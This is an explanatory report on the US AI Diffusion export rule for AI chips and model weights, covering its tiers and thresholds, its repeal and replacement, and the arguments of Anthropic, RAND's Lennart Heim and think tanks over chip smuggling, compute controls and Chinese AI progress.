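# Anthropic, Think Tanks and AI Safety Groups on the AI Diffusion Rule

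## What was the AI Diffusion rule, and what became of it?

The AI Diffusion rule was a US export regulation that set worldwide limits on sales of advanced AI chips and on transfers of the weights of the most powerful AI models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, issued the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. No company ever had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce it. BIS removed most of the rule from the regulations in November 2026.

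Earlier controls were aimed at China. In October 2022 BIS began requiring a license to ship advanced chips there because it judged that Chinese military and intelligence services would use them for planning, weapons design and surveillance. A year later it extended the requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips were delivered.

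Buyers in most other countries could still order any number of chips without a license, which made it easy to buy chips there on China's behalf. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the rule, cites public reports of Chinese companies that had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. Diversion is the usual word for moving exported chips, or access to them, to a buyer the government wants to exclude. Access matters because a Chinese company can rent compute, the computing power that AI chips deliver for training and running models, from a data center in a third country without any chip entering China.

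BIS responded by requiring a license to export advanced chips to any country, including allies, with exceptions for sales it considered safe. The exceptions were broader for some countries than for others.

### The three tiers

Commentators soon called the rule's three country groups tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 close allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS chose places whose governments already worked to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. The rule changed little for them. A company headquartered in Tier 1 could receive chips there without a license once it had signed a certification promising not to pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough compute to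 train a model above the rule's threshold for weights. The German subsidiary of an Indian company did not qualify, because its parent was headquartered outside Tier 1.

Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, most importantly China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists 22 such countries. BIS kept its strict policy for this group, which was to presume that it would deny any application.

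Every other country was in Tier 2. The market research firm TrendForce listed India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in this group, which also included many European Union countries, such as Poland and Portugal. Most of the argument over the rule has been about Tier 2.

### Getting chips into Tier 2

BIS wrote its limits in "total processing performance" (TPP), a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, converted the limits into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. By its conversion, which TrendForce reported, one H100 comes to a little over 15,800 TPP. The limits for Tier 2 then look like this:

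| Route | Limit in TPP | H100 equivalents | Counted toward the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order under the no-license threshold | 26.9 million per buyer per calendar year | about 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary license | 790 million per country, 2025 through 2027 | about 50,000 | Yes |
| National validated end user | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027, per company per country | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
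| Universal validated end user | Shares of the company's own total | No fixed number | No |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) allowed each buyer 1,700 H100 equivalents per calendar year without a license, though summaries of the rule often omit that the limit was per buyer and annual. The allowance applied to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries. The buyer had to certify to the seller that it was within the limit, and the seller had to forward the certificate to BIS within 30 days and give advance notice of any shipment of about 200 H100 equivalents. BIS did not limit the number of buyers in a country. Ten unrelated companies that each took the full allowance for three years would have accumulated about 51,000 H100 equivalents, slightly more than the country cap,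 and none of those chips would have counted toward it.

Larger buyers needed a license. BIS would presume approval until the licensed chips in a country reached the cap, and refuse applications after that. Each application had to include a purchase order, and chips that broke or left the country no longer counted toward the cap. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could have its country's cap doubled, to about 100,000 H100 equivalents. BIS set the cap in terms of computing performance, so the number of chips it allowed would have fallen as chips improved. BIS set no cap for after 2027 and promised to review the figures annually.

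Companies that wanted to build at scale had to become validated end users, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would approve in advance for chips above the ordinary limits in return for security and reporting duties. A national validated end user could have its headquarters anywhere outside Tier 3, and needed a separate authorization for each country where it operated. Its allocation grew each quarter, at a pace BIS set to keep the company's clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. By 2027 one such company could have held more than six times the country cap, and several could have operated in the same country. BIS confirmed in its guidance for companies, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that it would count these allocations separately. So a Tier 2 country whose companies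 could pass the vetting could have received more than the 50,000 figure suggests.

The vetting required applicants to avoid military and intelligence customers, as defined in the export regulations, and to remove from their supply chains any advanced chips and network equipment from Tier 3 companies. They had to meet FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud security. They also had to send BIS inventories twice a year, which for national validated end users included a list of current customers. Applicants for national status had to describe how they could verify that the chips were still in the approved country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers. Timing signals in this way is a simple form of location verification, which means using technical methods to check where a chip is.

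Universal validated end users were companies with headquarters in Tier 1, and the large American cloud providers were the obvious candidates. One authorization let such a company build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3 if it gave 180 days' notice of each new site. An American company had to keep at least 50 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and at least 75 percent in Tier 1, and could put no more than 7 percent in any single Tier 2 country. If it owned a million H100 equivalents, it could place up to 250,000 in Tier 2, with up to 70,000 of those in a single country such as Malaysia. The 75 and 7 percent requirements also applied to companies from other Tier 1 countries, but those companies did not have to build in the United States.

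### The control on model weights

The second half of the rule introduced a new kind of control, covering closed-weight models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Sending the weights of such a model abroad would require a license, and BIS would presume denial for any recipient headquartered outside Tier 1. Tier 1 companies would not need a license to store the weights anywhere outside Tier 3, as long as the facility met certain security requirements.

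BIS called training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and left room for a better measure. It set the threshold at 10^26 because developers already stored weaker models on servers around the world and foreign developers offered comparable ones, so controlling those models would have achieved little. The government's experts believed the next generation would significantly lower the barriers to dangerous uses.

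Published weights were exempt. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold at the time, and judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for now. A company could also train a published model further, using up to 2 × 10^25 operations (more in some cases), and keep the result private without falling under the control. A closed model was also exempt if it was less capable than the best published one, since there would be no reason to steal it. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

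BIS also addressed weights that developers produce on rented machines. It added a "red flag" for cloud providers, a warning sign that exporters must look into. If a provider was helping to train a model above the threshold for a company headquartered outside Tier 1, or for that company's American subsidiary, it had to ask whether the customer meant to take the weights abroad. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that let the weights leave without a license risked aiding and abetting a violation. In Tier 1 data centers, the buyers' certification ruled out such rentals unless BIS gave permission. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights that anyone produced outside the United States on chips under US control. It put no new restriction on using a finished model through an app or a programming interface, so customers in Tier 2 could keep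 using the most advanced American models that way.

### Withdrawal and replacement

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, two days later. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to meet the security requirements for storing weights. The comment period also ran to May 15, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 comments.

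On May 13 BIS announced that the Commerce Department had begun to rescind the rule. The reasons it gave, quoted by the research firm Kharon, were that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and had damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised both a formal notice of repeal and a replacement, according to an update to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden* (2025). BIS also issued three guidance documents with the announcement, which Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists as a policy statement on chips for training AI models, advice to industry on preventing diversion, and guidance on how an existing prohibition applied to China's own advanced chips.

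The formal repeal then took 18 months. Until then the rule stayed in the regulations, but nobody enforced it. A copy that the reference site CustomsMobile checked on August 26, 2026 still contained the 25 and 7 percent limits on placing compute outside Tier 1. This caused some confusion about which duties had survived. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) reported that in June 2026 BIS had to explain that companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country still needed licenses wherever they were, because that requirement was older than the rule. Policy toward China itself had already loosened in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, under conditions, for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200.

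The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed the rule through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the new rule. (By executive order, the administration now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence.") The repeal ended the worldwide license requirement and the country caps that depended on it. It also ended the control on model weights, without a replacement. BIS kept a few parts of the old rule, including an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote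 Access and Advanced* (2026) explains.

In late 2026, whether a seller needs a license to export advanced chips to a former Tier 2 country therefore depends on the country. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil require one because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, but buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Countries that came under control in 2023 are again subject to that year's license requirement. For other countries, such as Switzerland and India, the destination alone no longer triggers a license requirement, though the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the group of five where it does.

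BIS now controls rentals directly. Exporters need a license to send chips to a data center in any country if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100 equivalents, to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days to get a license. BIS decides case by case and exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. For Chinese customers, this limit is much lower than the one in the AI Diffusion rule's certification, which ruled out only rentals large enough to train a model above the weight threshold of 10^26 operations. That much training would take something like ten years on 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the 12 million TPP threshold and how BIS adds up linked data centers. Comments are open until January 19, 2027.

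Supporters of the AI Diffusion rule included the AI developer Anthropic, Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), CSIS, the Institute for Progress and several AI safety groups. Their positions ranged from endorsing the rule with adjustments to sharing its aims but wanting substantial changes.

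## Why would controlling chips and model weights slow dangerous proliferation?

The case for the rule is that the most capable AI systems need very large amounts of compute, and companies in the United States and allied countries control most of the supply. The US government can therefore influence who obtains dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons design or cyberattacks, by deciding who obtains chips. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a detailed analysis published the day after BIS issued the rule, Lennart Heim (2025) calls compute a "strategic leverage point" for shaping how AI spreads. He discussed the reasoning again with Janet Egan of CNAS on a Lawfare podcast, published as *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025).

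### From chips to capabilities

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to stop at a border, whereas an advanced chip is a physical object that costs $20,000 or more. Heim claimed only that a government can control compute, not that it matters more than the other two inputs. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) had already argued more generally that outsiders can detect large concentrations of chips, sellers can withhold them from particular buyers, regulators can count them, and very few companies can make them.

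More compute helps AI developers at several stages. Larger models trained on more data have tended to perform better, and newer "reasoning" models also improve when they use more compute on each question. Developers then need chips to serve their users. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that developers also use compute to run research experiments and produce synthetic training data. It cites a report that OpenAI spent nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries.

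Heim concluded only that a country short of chips might train one leading model while a better-supplied rival trains ten, and that it could run fewer copies afterwards. This matters a great deal if the worry is a state that wants to use AI throughout its army and surveillance system, but less if the worry is a small group that needs a single capable model to help it build a weapon.

The argument also assumes that chip production will stay concentrated in a few countries. Egan thought it would, because no other country was likely to spend the money and time needed to reproduce the supply chain. She compared chips to critical minerals, where the United States and its partners had complained for eight or nine years about depending on China and had still not diversified much. All the allies that matter for chipmaking were in Tier 1. But even this supply chain leaked when the Taiwanese manufacturer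 TSMC made chips for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, through a proxy, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a RAND commentary by Heim.

Heim considered diversion, through smuggling or remote use, the main reason to extend the controls beyond China. Because he was concerned with who ends up using the compute, he liked the advantage the rule gave large American cloud companies. He would trust a Microsoft data center in the United Arab Emirates more than one run by a local firm. SemiAnalysis (2025), a chip research firm, also concluded that the rule narrowed the loopholes, while arguably making foreign expansion easier for Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

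One argument for worldwide controls is that smugglers can move to countries that narrower controls don't cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, observed that after the United States restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. It expected new controls there to push smuggling on to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America, and thought officials might eventually tire of adding countries one by one and return to something like the three tiers. The replacement rule of November 2026, which lists four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, continues the country-by-country approach.

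### Why weights needed protection too

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than its developer needed to train it. Strict limits on chips also make theft more attractive, because they make it harder to train a model of one's own. The rule's controls on chips and on weights therefore depended on each other.

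Heim saw a large gap in the rule's protection of model weights. Export law applies when something leaves the country, so the rule's security requirements covered weights stored abroad but not those in the United States, where most of the leading models are trained and run. He thought a thief was much more likely to hack into a network than to steal the right drive from a data center, and he considered American providers still vulnerable. The rule could not fix this, and he wanted domestic requirements as well.

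To reassure Tier 2 countries, Heim pointed out that they could still use American models over the internet. But a user can also trick a model into helping with an attack over the internet, without having the chips or weights. In June 2026, the government restricted this kind of access to one model. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline within days of its release, after BIS restricted foreign access to it in a private letter, apparently because of a concern about jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

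### How long training takes under each limit

Some arithmetic shows what the chip limits could do. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of that. The time needed is then

training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × 989 trillion × 0.4).

The table applies this to the rule's limits and to BIS's November 2026 limit on rentals to Chinese companies. The middle column of times is for 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the rule began to control weights.

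| H100 equivalents | Corresponding limit | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | Rentals to Chinese companies, 2026 rule | 13 months | 10.5 years | 105 years |
| 1,699 | No-license threshold | 5.7 months | 4.7 years | 47 years |
| 49,901 | Country cap | 6 days | 59 days | 1.6 years |
| 320,000 | National validated end user, 2027 | 22 hours | 9 days | 3 months |

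A buyer under the no-license threshold could not realistically have trained a model at 10^26 operations with one year's allowance, because the model would have been obsolete long before training finished. But the allowance renewed each calendar year, and a buyer who bought the full amount every January would have reached 10^26 operations in about two years and seven months.

The country cap did much less to keep a country below that level. A single company holding all the chips allowed under the cap could have trained such a model in two months, and then trained another. The cap would have restricted training at the next level, 10^27 operations, as well as how many models a country could train and how many people it could serve. Because it limited scale, the cap is hard to defend as a barrier against any one dangerous model. All these times would roughly halve with 8-bit arithmetic, which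 some developers already use.

Useful models can also be much smaller. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. Egan said it was trained on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips for $6 million, and the company's technical report gives 2.8 million chip-hours. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, so a buyer could have acquired 1,699 H100s without a license and repeated the training run in about ten weeks.

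### Did earlier controls slow China?

DeepSeek released V3 a few weeks before the rule and its reasoning model R1 a week after it. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* says American policy swung within that week "from extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt". The American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, took DeepSeek as a sign that clever engineering can make up for a shortage of compute.

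Heim and Egan were less surprised. Developers everywhere learn to do more with the same compute each year, and Heim thought DeepSeek's efficiency gains might fit that trend. American companies could adopt the same methods and apply them to many more chips. V3 is also a poor test of the controls because DeepSeek trained it on H800s. Nvidia had designed that chip to comply with the October 2022 limits and could legally sell it to China until BIS tightened the limits a year later.

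Supporters of the controls often cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same results. DeepSeek's V3 model suggests that the company then closed much of that efficiency gap. The chip shortage evidently hurt DeepSeek, but it also gave the company a strong reason to economize on compute.

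Broader data are also ambiguous. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute used for leading training runs grew about fivefold a year in American labs and threefold in Chinese ones, which widens the gap by a factor of four to five every three years. The chip controls cannot have started the Chinese slowdown, which Epoch dates to late 2021, almost a year before the first of them. They may have prolonged it, but the growth rates alone are not enough to show that.

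By 2025 Heim was distinguishing the quality of China's models from the quantity of its compute. According to Longterm Wiki, he expected Chinese models to match American ones on benchmarks that year, while the United States kept a larger lead in total compute. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. CNAS (2025) also argued, half a year after R1, that breakthroughs in AI still depended on compute.

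Figures on chip production support the second half of Heim's view. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, cites a 2025 estimate by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. It also cites Huawei's target of 600,000 Ascend 910C chips, its top model, for 2026. CEPA judges that there is still a material gap with Nvidia's best systems for training. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

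Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may partly explain how Chinese models have stayed close to American ones with so much less compute. The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that three US security agencies had accused six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an American official said that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap is narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

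The dispute matters for the rule because distillation needs only the answers a model gives its users, so a license requirement for weights does not stop it. If the American official is right, chip controls have held back China's independent progress more than the benchmarks suggest, but Chinese developers have got around them through distillation, which neither the rule's chip controls nor its weight controls would have blocked.

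### Would Chinese suppliers fill the gap?

The most common objection in January 2025 was that countries denied American chips would buy Chinese ones, so the United States would lose sales and influence and AI chips would spread anyway. Heim took this seriously but saw little sign that it was happening. Epoch's database held about 800 AI models, including 250 for which the hardware was known, and he found two trained on Huawei chips. A colleague who surveyed data centers around the world had found few Chinese chips. Heim estimated that Huawei's best available chip was at least four years behind Nvidia's, with weaker software, and doubted that Huawei could produce enough to export.

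The database count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the hardware was unknown for more than two thirds of the models and a company's choice of chips at home reveals little about what Malaysia or Egypt might buy. The argument about volume is better. Even if Huawei had exported all 200,000 chips in Kessler's estimate, they would have supplied only four countries up to the cap, and they were less powerful than the H100. CEPA notes that this output was a fraction of what Chinese customers wanted.

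Heim told Frazier and colleagues that someone should recheck the situation every year, and by late 2026 it had changed somewhat. Huawei's Eric Xu said that its Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, though ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report, notes that the company itself cautioned that market shares are hard to measure. The next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) says that Huawei still trails Nvidia's top products but is exploring foreign markets. These include Latin America, where the head of its regional cloud business said it was considering deploying Ascend chips, as Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

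Malaysia is the most advanced case. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the government was seriously considering Huawei hardware for a national project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), in a story Deccan Chronicle carried as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). A Ukrainian version, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), adds that this would be the first known case of a foreign government formally choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. Huawei was also competing to build a data center for Egypt's government, and the Trump administration was preparing a rival offer. But Malaysia had not announced a supplier, and the number of chips was unclear, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026).

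Heim's prediction has held up on volume, with the possible exception of Malaysia. That case does not clearly support the critics, because nobody was enforcing a cap on Malaysia when it began to look at Huawei. Its stated aim was greater control over national data, which a country might want with or without American limits. Egan had observed that governments interested in such "sovereign AI" were not always willing to pay for it. She doubted that they would leave the American chip supply chain, but worried that the rule would erode trust in the United States and affect technology supply chains more widely.

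### What happens when training gets cheaper?

Falling training costs are a harder problem for the argument, since they weaken any fixed limit on compute. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models how better hardware and algorithms steadily reduce the cost of reproducing a capability once a leading developer has demonstrated it. More actors then find it worth acquiring, and authorities may eventually be unable to sustain the effort needed to stop them. In such a model, the question is how long chip controls can delay proliferation.

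A disclosure by Anthropic suggests that the controls may slow proliferation less than the rule's designers assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported on December 4 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them considerably fewer. Some had advanced the state of the art. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

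Unless BIS had changed it, the threshold meant to catch the next generation of models would therefore have missed much of that generation, including most of the year's Claude models. Some of these were among the best in the world when they came out. The exemption for closed models weaker than the best published one would have narrowed the control on weights further as Chinese open models improved.

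Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew a similar lesson for AI regulation. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for rules on large developers, and wants regulators to look at actual capabilities as well. In the AI Diffusion rule, a lower threshold would have caused a different problem, because a buyer under the no-license chip limit could reach 10^25 operations in less than six months. Companies could have freely bought enough chips to train models whose weights the government considered too dangerous to export.

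In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for slowing proliferation through compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had referred only to most models. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 had taken about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that newer methods could now match it with about 10^26. If so, the strongest models remain out of reach for a buyer with 1,700 chips, but a saving of that size would cut the table's 4.7 years to 19 months for the same result.

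Cheaper training runs have not reduced the demand for chips. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year while most of its models stayed below the 10^26 threshold for controlling weights, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers use compute for experiments, further training and serving customers, as well as for the single large run that the threshold applied to. A limit on the total number of chips affects all these uses, so the argument for controlling chips has held up better than the argument for the threshold.

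## What did Anthropic ask the government to change?

Anthropic wanted the government to keep the AI Diffusion rule and tighten parts of it. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed with the Commerce Department on April 29, 2025, asked officials to enforce the rule on schedule, let some Tier 2 countries earn more chips, lower the no-license threshold and give BIS more money for enforcement. Anthropic (2025) had already asked for the lower threshold, the funding and anti-smuggling agreements with foreign governments, partly in the same words, in its March 6 submission on the administration's planned AI Action Plan. That submission also asked for controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and the administration imposed them before the April filing.

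Anthropic considered the matter urgent because it expected AI systems that matched Nobel Prize winners in most fields as early as late 2026 or 2027, and thought the first country to build them would gain a decisive advantage. It argued that officials should make any amendments while the rule was in force, since a pause would give Chinese buyers time to stockpile chips. As evidence, it cited Chinese orders for 1.3 million H20 chips, worth $16 billion, placed before the government restricted that chip. But Nvidia could legally sell the H20 to China at the time, so the orders are weak evidence of stockpiling through third countries. BIS dropped the rule two weeks after the filing.

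### Agreements with Tier 2 governments

Anthropic suggested that Tier 2 countries with strong data center security and export controls should be able to move up a tier or receive more chips, for instance by signing an agreement with Washington on preventing smuggling. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign one before they could host data centers with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. Such a country would have to:

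- align its export controls with those of the United States;
- take measures against chip smuggling and against remote access to compute from China;
- stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

BIS had already offered to double a country's cap in return for security assurances. Anthropic's proposal would have required an agreement from risky countries, which it did not name. As written, the proposal made no exception for data centers run by vetted American companies, whose chips did not count toward the country cap. Its limit was also based on the number of chips instead of computing performance, so it would have loosened with each new generation of hardware.

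Anthropic only briefly mentioned the rule's other half, the control on model weights. It recommended "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights" and did not discuss the threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic wrote more about theft in its March submission, warning that the loss of a single leading model could damage the whole system of export controls. It asked for closer cooperation between AI companies and intelligence agencies, and federal standards for securing the clusters that train and run models. These requests addressed the gap Heim had found in the protection of weights stored in the United States.

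### How much would a lower threshold have helped?

Tier 2 buyers could get up to 1,700 H100s without a license. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a blog post that accompanied its filing, Anthropic valued an order of that size at roughly $40 million and warned that smugglers could make "multiple purchases just under this limit". Anthropic wanted the End-User Review Committee, the interagency group that decides which foreign companies go on the US trade blacklist, to choose a new limit, and did not propose one itself.

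The loophole was harder to use than it sounds, because the limit was annual and covered subsidiaries. A company that kept placing orders just under the limit would have broken the rule, so a smuggler would have needed many companies with no visible common owner. But shell companies are cheap, and thirty of them ordering 1,699 H100s each would have received 50,970, more than the country cap of 49,901, for about $1.2 billion and without a license.

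The table shows how many unrelated buyers it would have taken to exceed the cap at different thresholds. The last column shows how long one buyer would need to train a model with 10^25 operations on a single year's allowance, under the same assumptions as before.

| H100s per buyer per year | Approximate value | Buyers needed in one year | Buyers needed over three years | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
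|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,699 | $40 million | 30 | 10 | 5.7 months |
| 1,000 | $24 million | 50 | 17 | 9.6 months |
| 500 | $12 million | 100 | 34 | 19 months |
| 100 | $2.4 million | 500 | 167 | 8 years |

A threshold of 500 would therefore have forced a smuggler to run 100 companies instead of 30. If, for illustration, BIS had a 2 percent chance of exposing each company, a network of 30 would escape detection entirely about 55 percent of the time, and a network of 100 about 13 percent. But a smuggler who loses one company out of 100 still gets nearly all the chips, unless investigators can trace the others from it. A lower threshold would mainly have given investigators more leads, and BIS would have needed the staff to follow them.

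A lower threshold would also have burdened legitimate buyers. At a threshold of 500, a university or start-up that wanted 1,000 H100s would have needed a license, and its chips would have used up part of the country cap. In many small countries, the cap would hardly have affected buyers, but the wait for a license might have. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* says that license processing slowed on average after the change of administration, amid heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown. Anthropic recognized the trade-off and left it to the committee to decide. Without more licensing staff, a threshold as low as 100 would probably have caused more trouble for small buyers than for a well-funded smuggler.

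### How good was the smuggling evidence?

Anthropic's best example came from Singapore, a Tier 2 country. Prosecutors there alleged that local firms had run a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. That is about the value of ten orders at the no-license limit.

Some of the other examples were much weaker, and two were not evidence of AI chip smuggling. Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps", but the news story in its footnote is about a woman who carried more than 200 Intel Alder Lake processors, which are made for ordinary personal computers. It also cited an operation that sent 53,000 banned chips, worth $12 million, to China through a South Korean company. Those chips averaged about $226 each, around a hundredth of the price of an H100, and the operation began in August 2020, more than two years before the first American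 controls on AI chips. A third story, about processors packed with live lobsters, did involve Nvidia hardware, but Anthropic did not give the model or the quantity.

In May 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about how smugglers move "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics", Fortune reported. Nvidia had a point about the baby bump anecdote, but its criticism did not address the more serious allegations that companies bought whole servers and shipped them as freight.

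Better evidence of smuggling came later. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China the year before, nearly three times the country cap, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) says federal prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Kessler's July testimony to a House committee, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), apparently describes the same case, an indictment of three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme that ran through Southeast Asia.

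The most revealing example is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that is under investigation by US officials and denies wrongdoing. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, traces the company's rise, drawing partly on New York Times reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS tightened its controls on Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, ownership of Megaspeed passed to a newly formed Singaporean company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. But it obtained a commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing, and it bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. The sellers needed no license because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

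Under the AI Diffusion rule, Megaspeed could have bought about $40 million worth of chips a year on those terms. To buy more, it would have needed a license or approval as a validated end user, and either application would have given BIS a chance to ask who owned the company and where its money came from. The rule would have come too late for anything bought before May 2025, and an overworked official might still have approved the application. Even so, the case is a good argument for Anthropic's request to keep the worldwide license requirement. It offers much less evidence about the no-license threshold, because Megaspeed had no need to split its orders.

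For years, Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that China was getting the company's most advanced chips through smuggling. Huang changed position on December 3, 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports. He also said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, a month after the "tall tales" statement. McGuire adds that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

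Huang did not accept blame. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he says that, to the best of his belief, Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed but did not get a number. The testimony therefore settles the old argument over whether Nvidia's AI chips are smuggled at all, but it does not narrow the wide range in CNAS's estimate.

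### Would American data centers have moved abroad?

Anthropic also defended the rule as industrial policy. In its April comment, it argued that AI chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build enough data centers both in the United States and overseas. Foreign governments were offering investment and energy, so without export limits much of the construction would happen abroad. Within three to five years, Anthropic said, the United States might depend on foreign data centers to run its AI models and perhaps to train them. It compared this risk with what happened in semiconductors, where the American share of world production has fallen from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent, and in solar panels and batteries, where Chinese firms now dominate.

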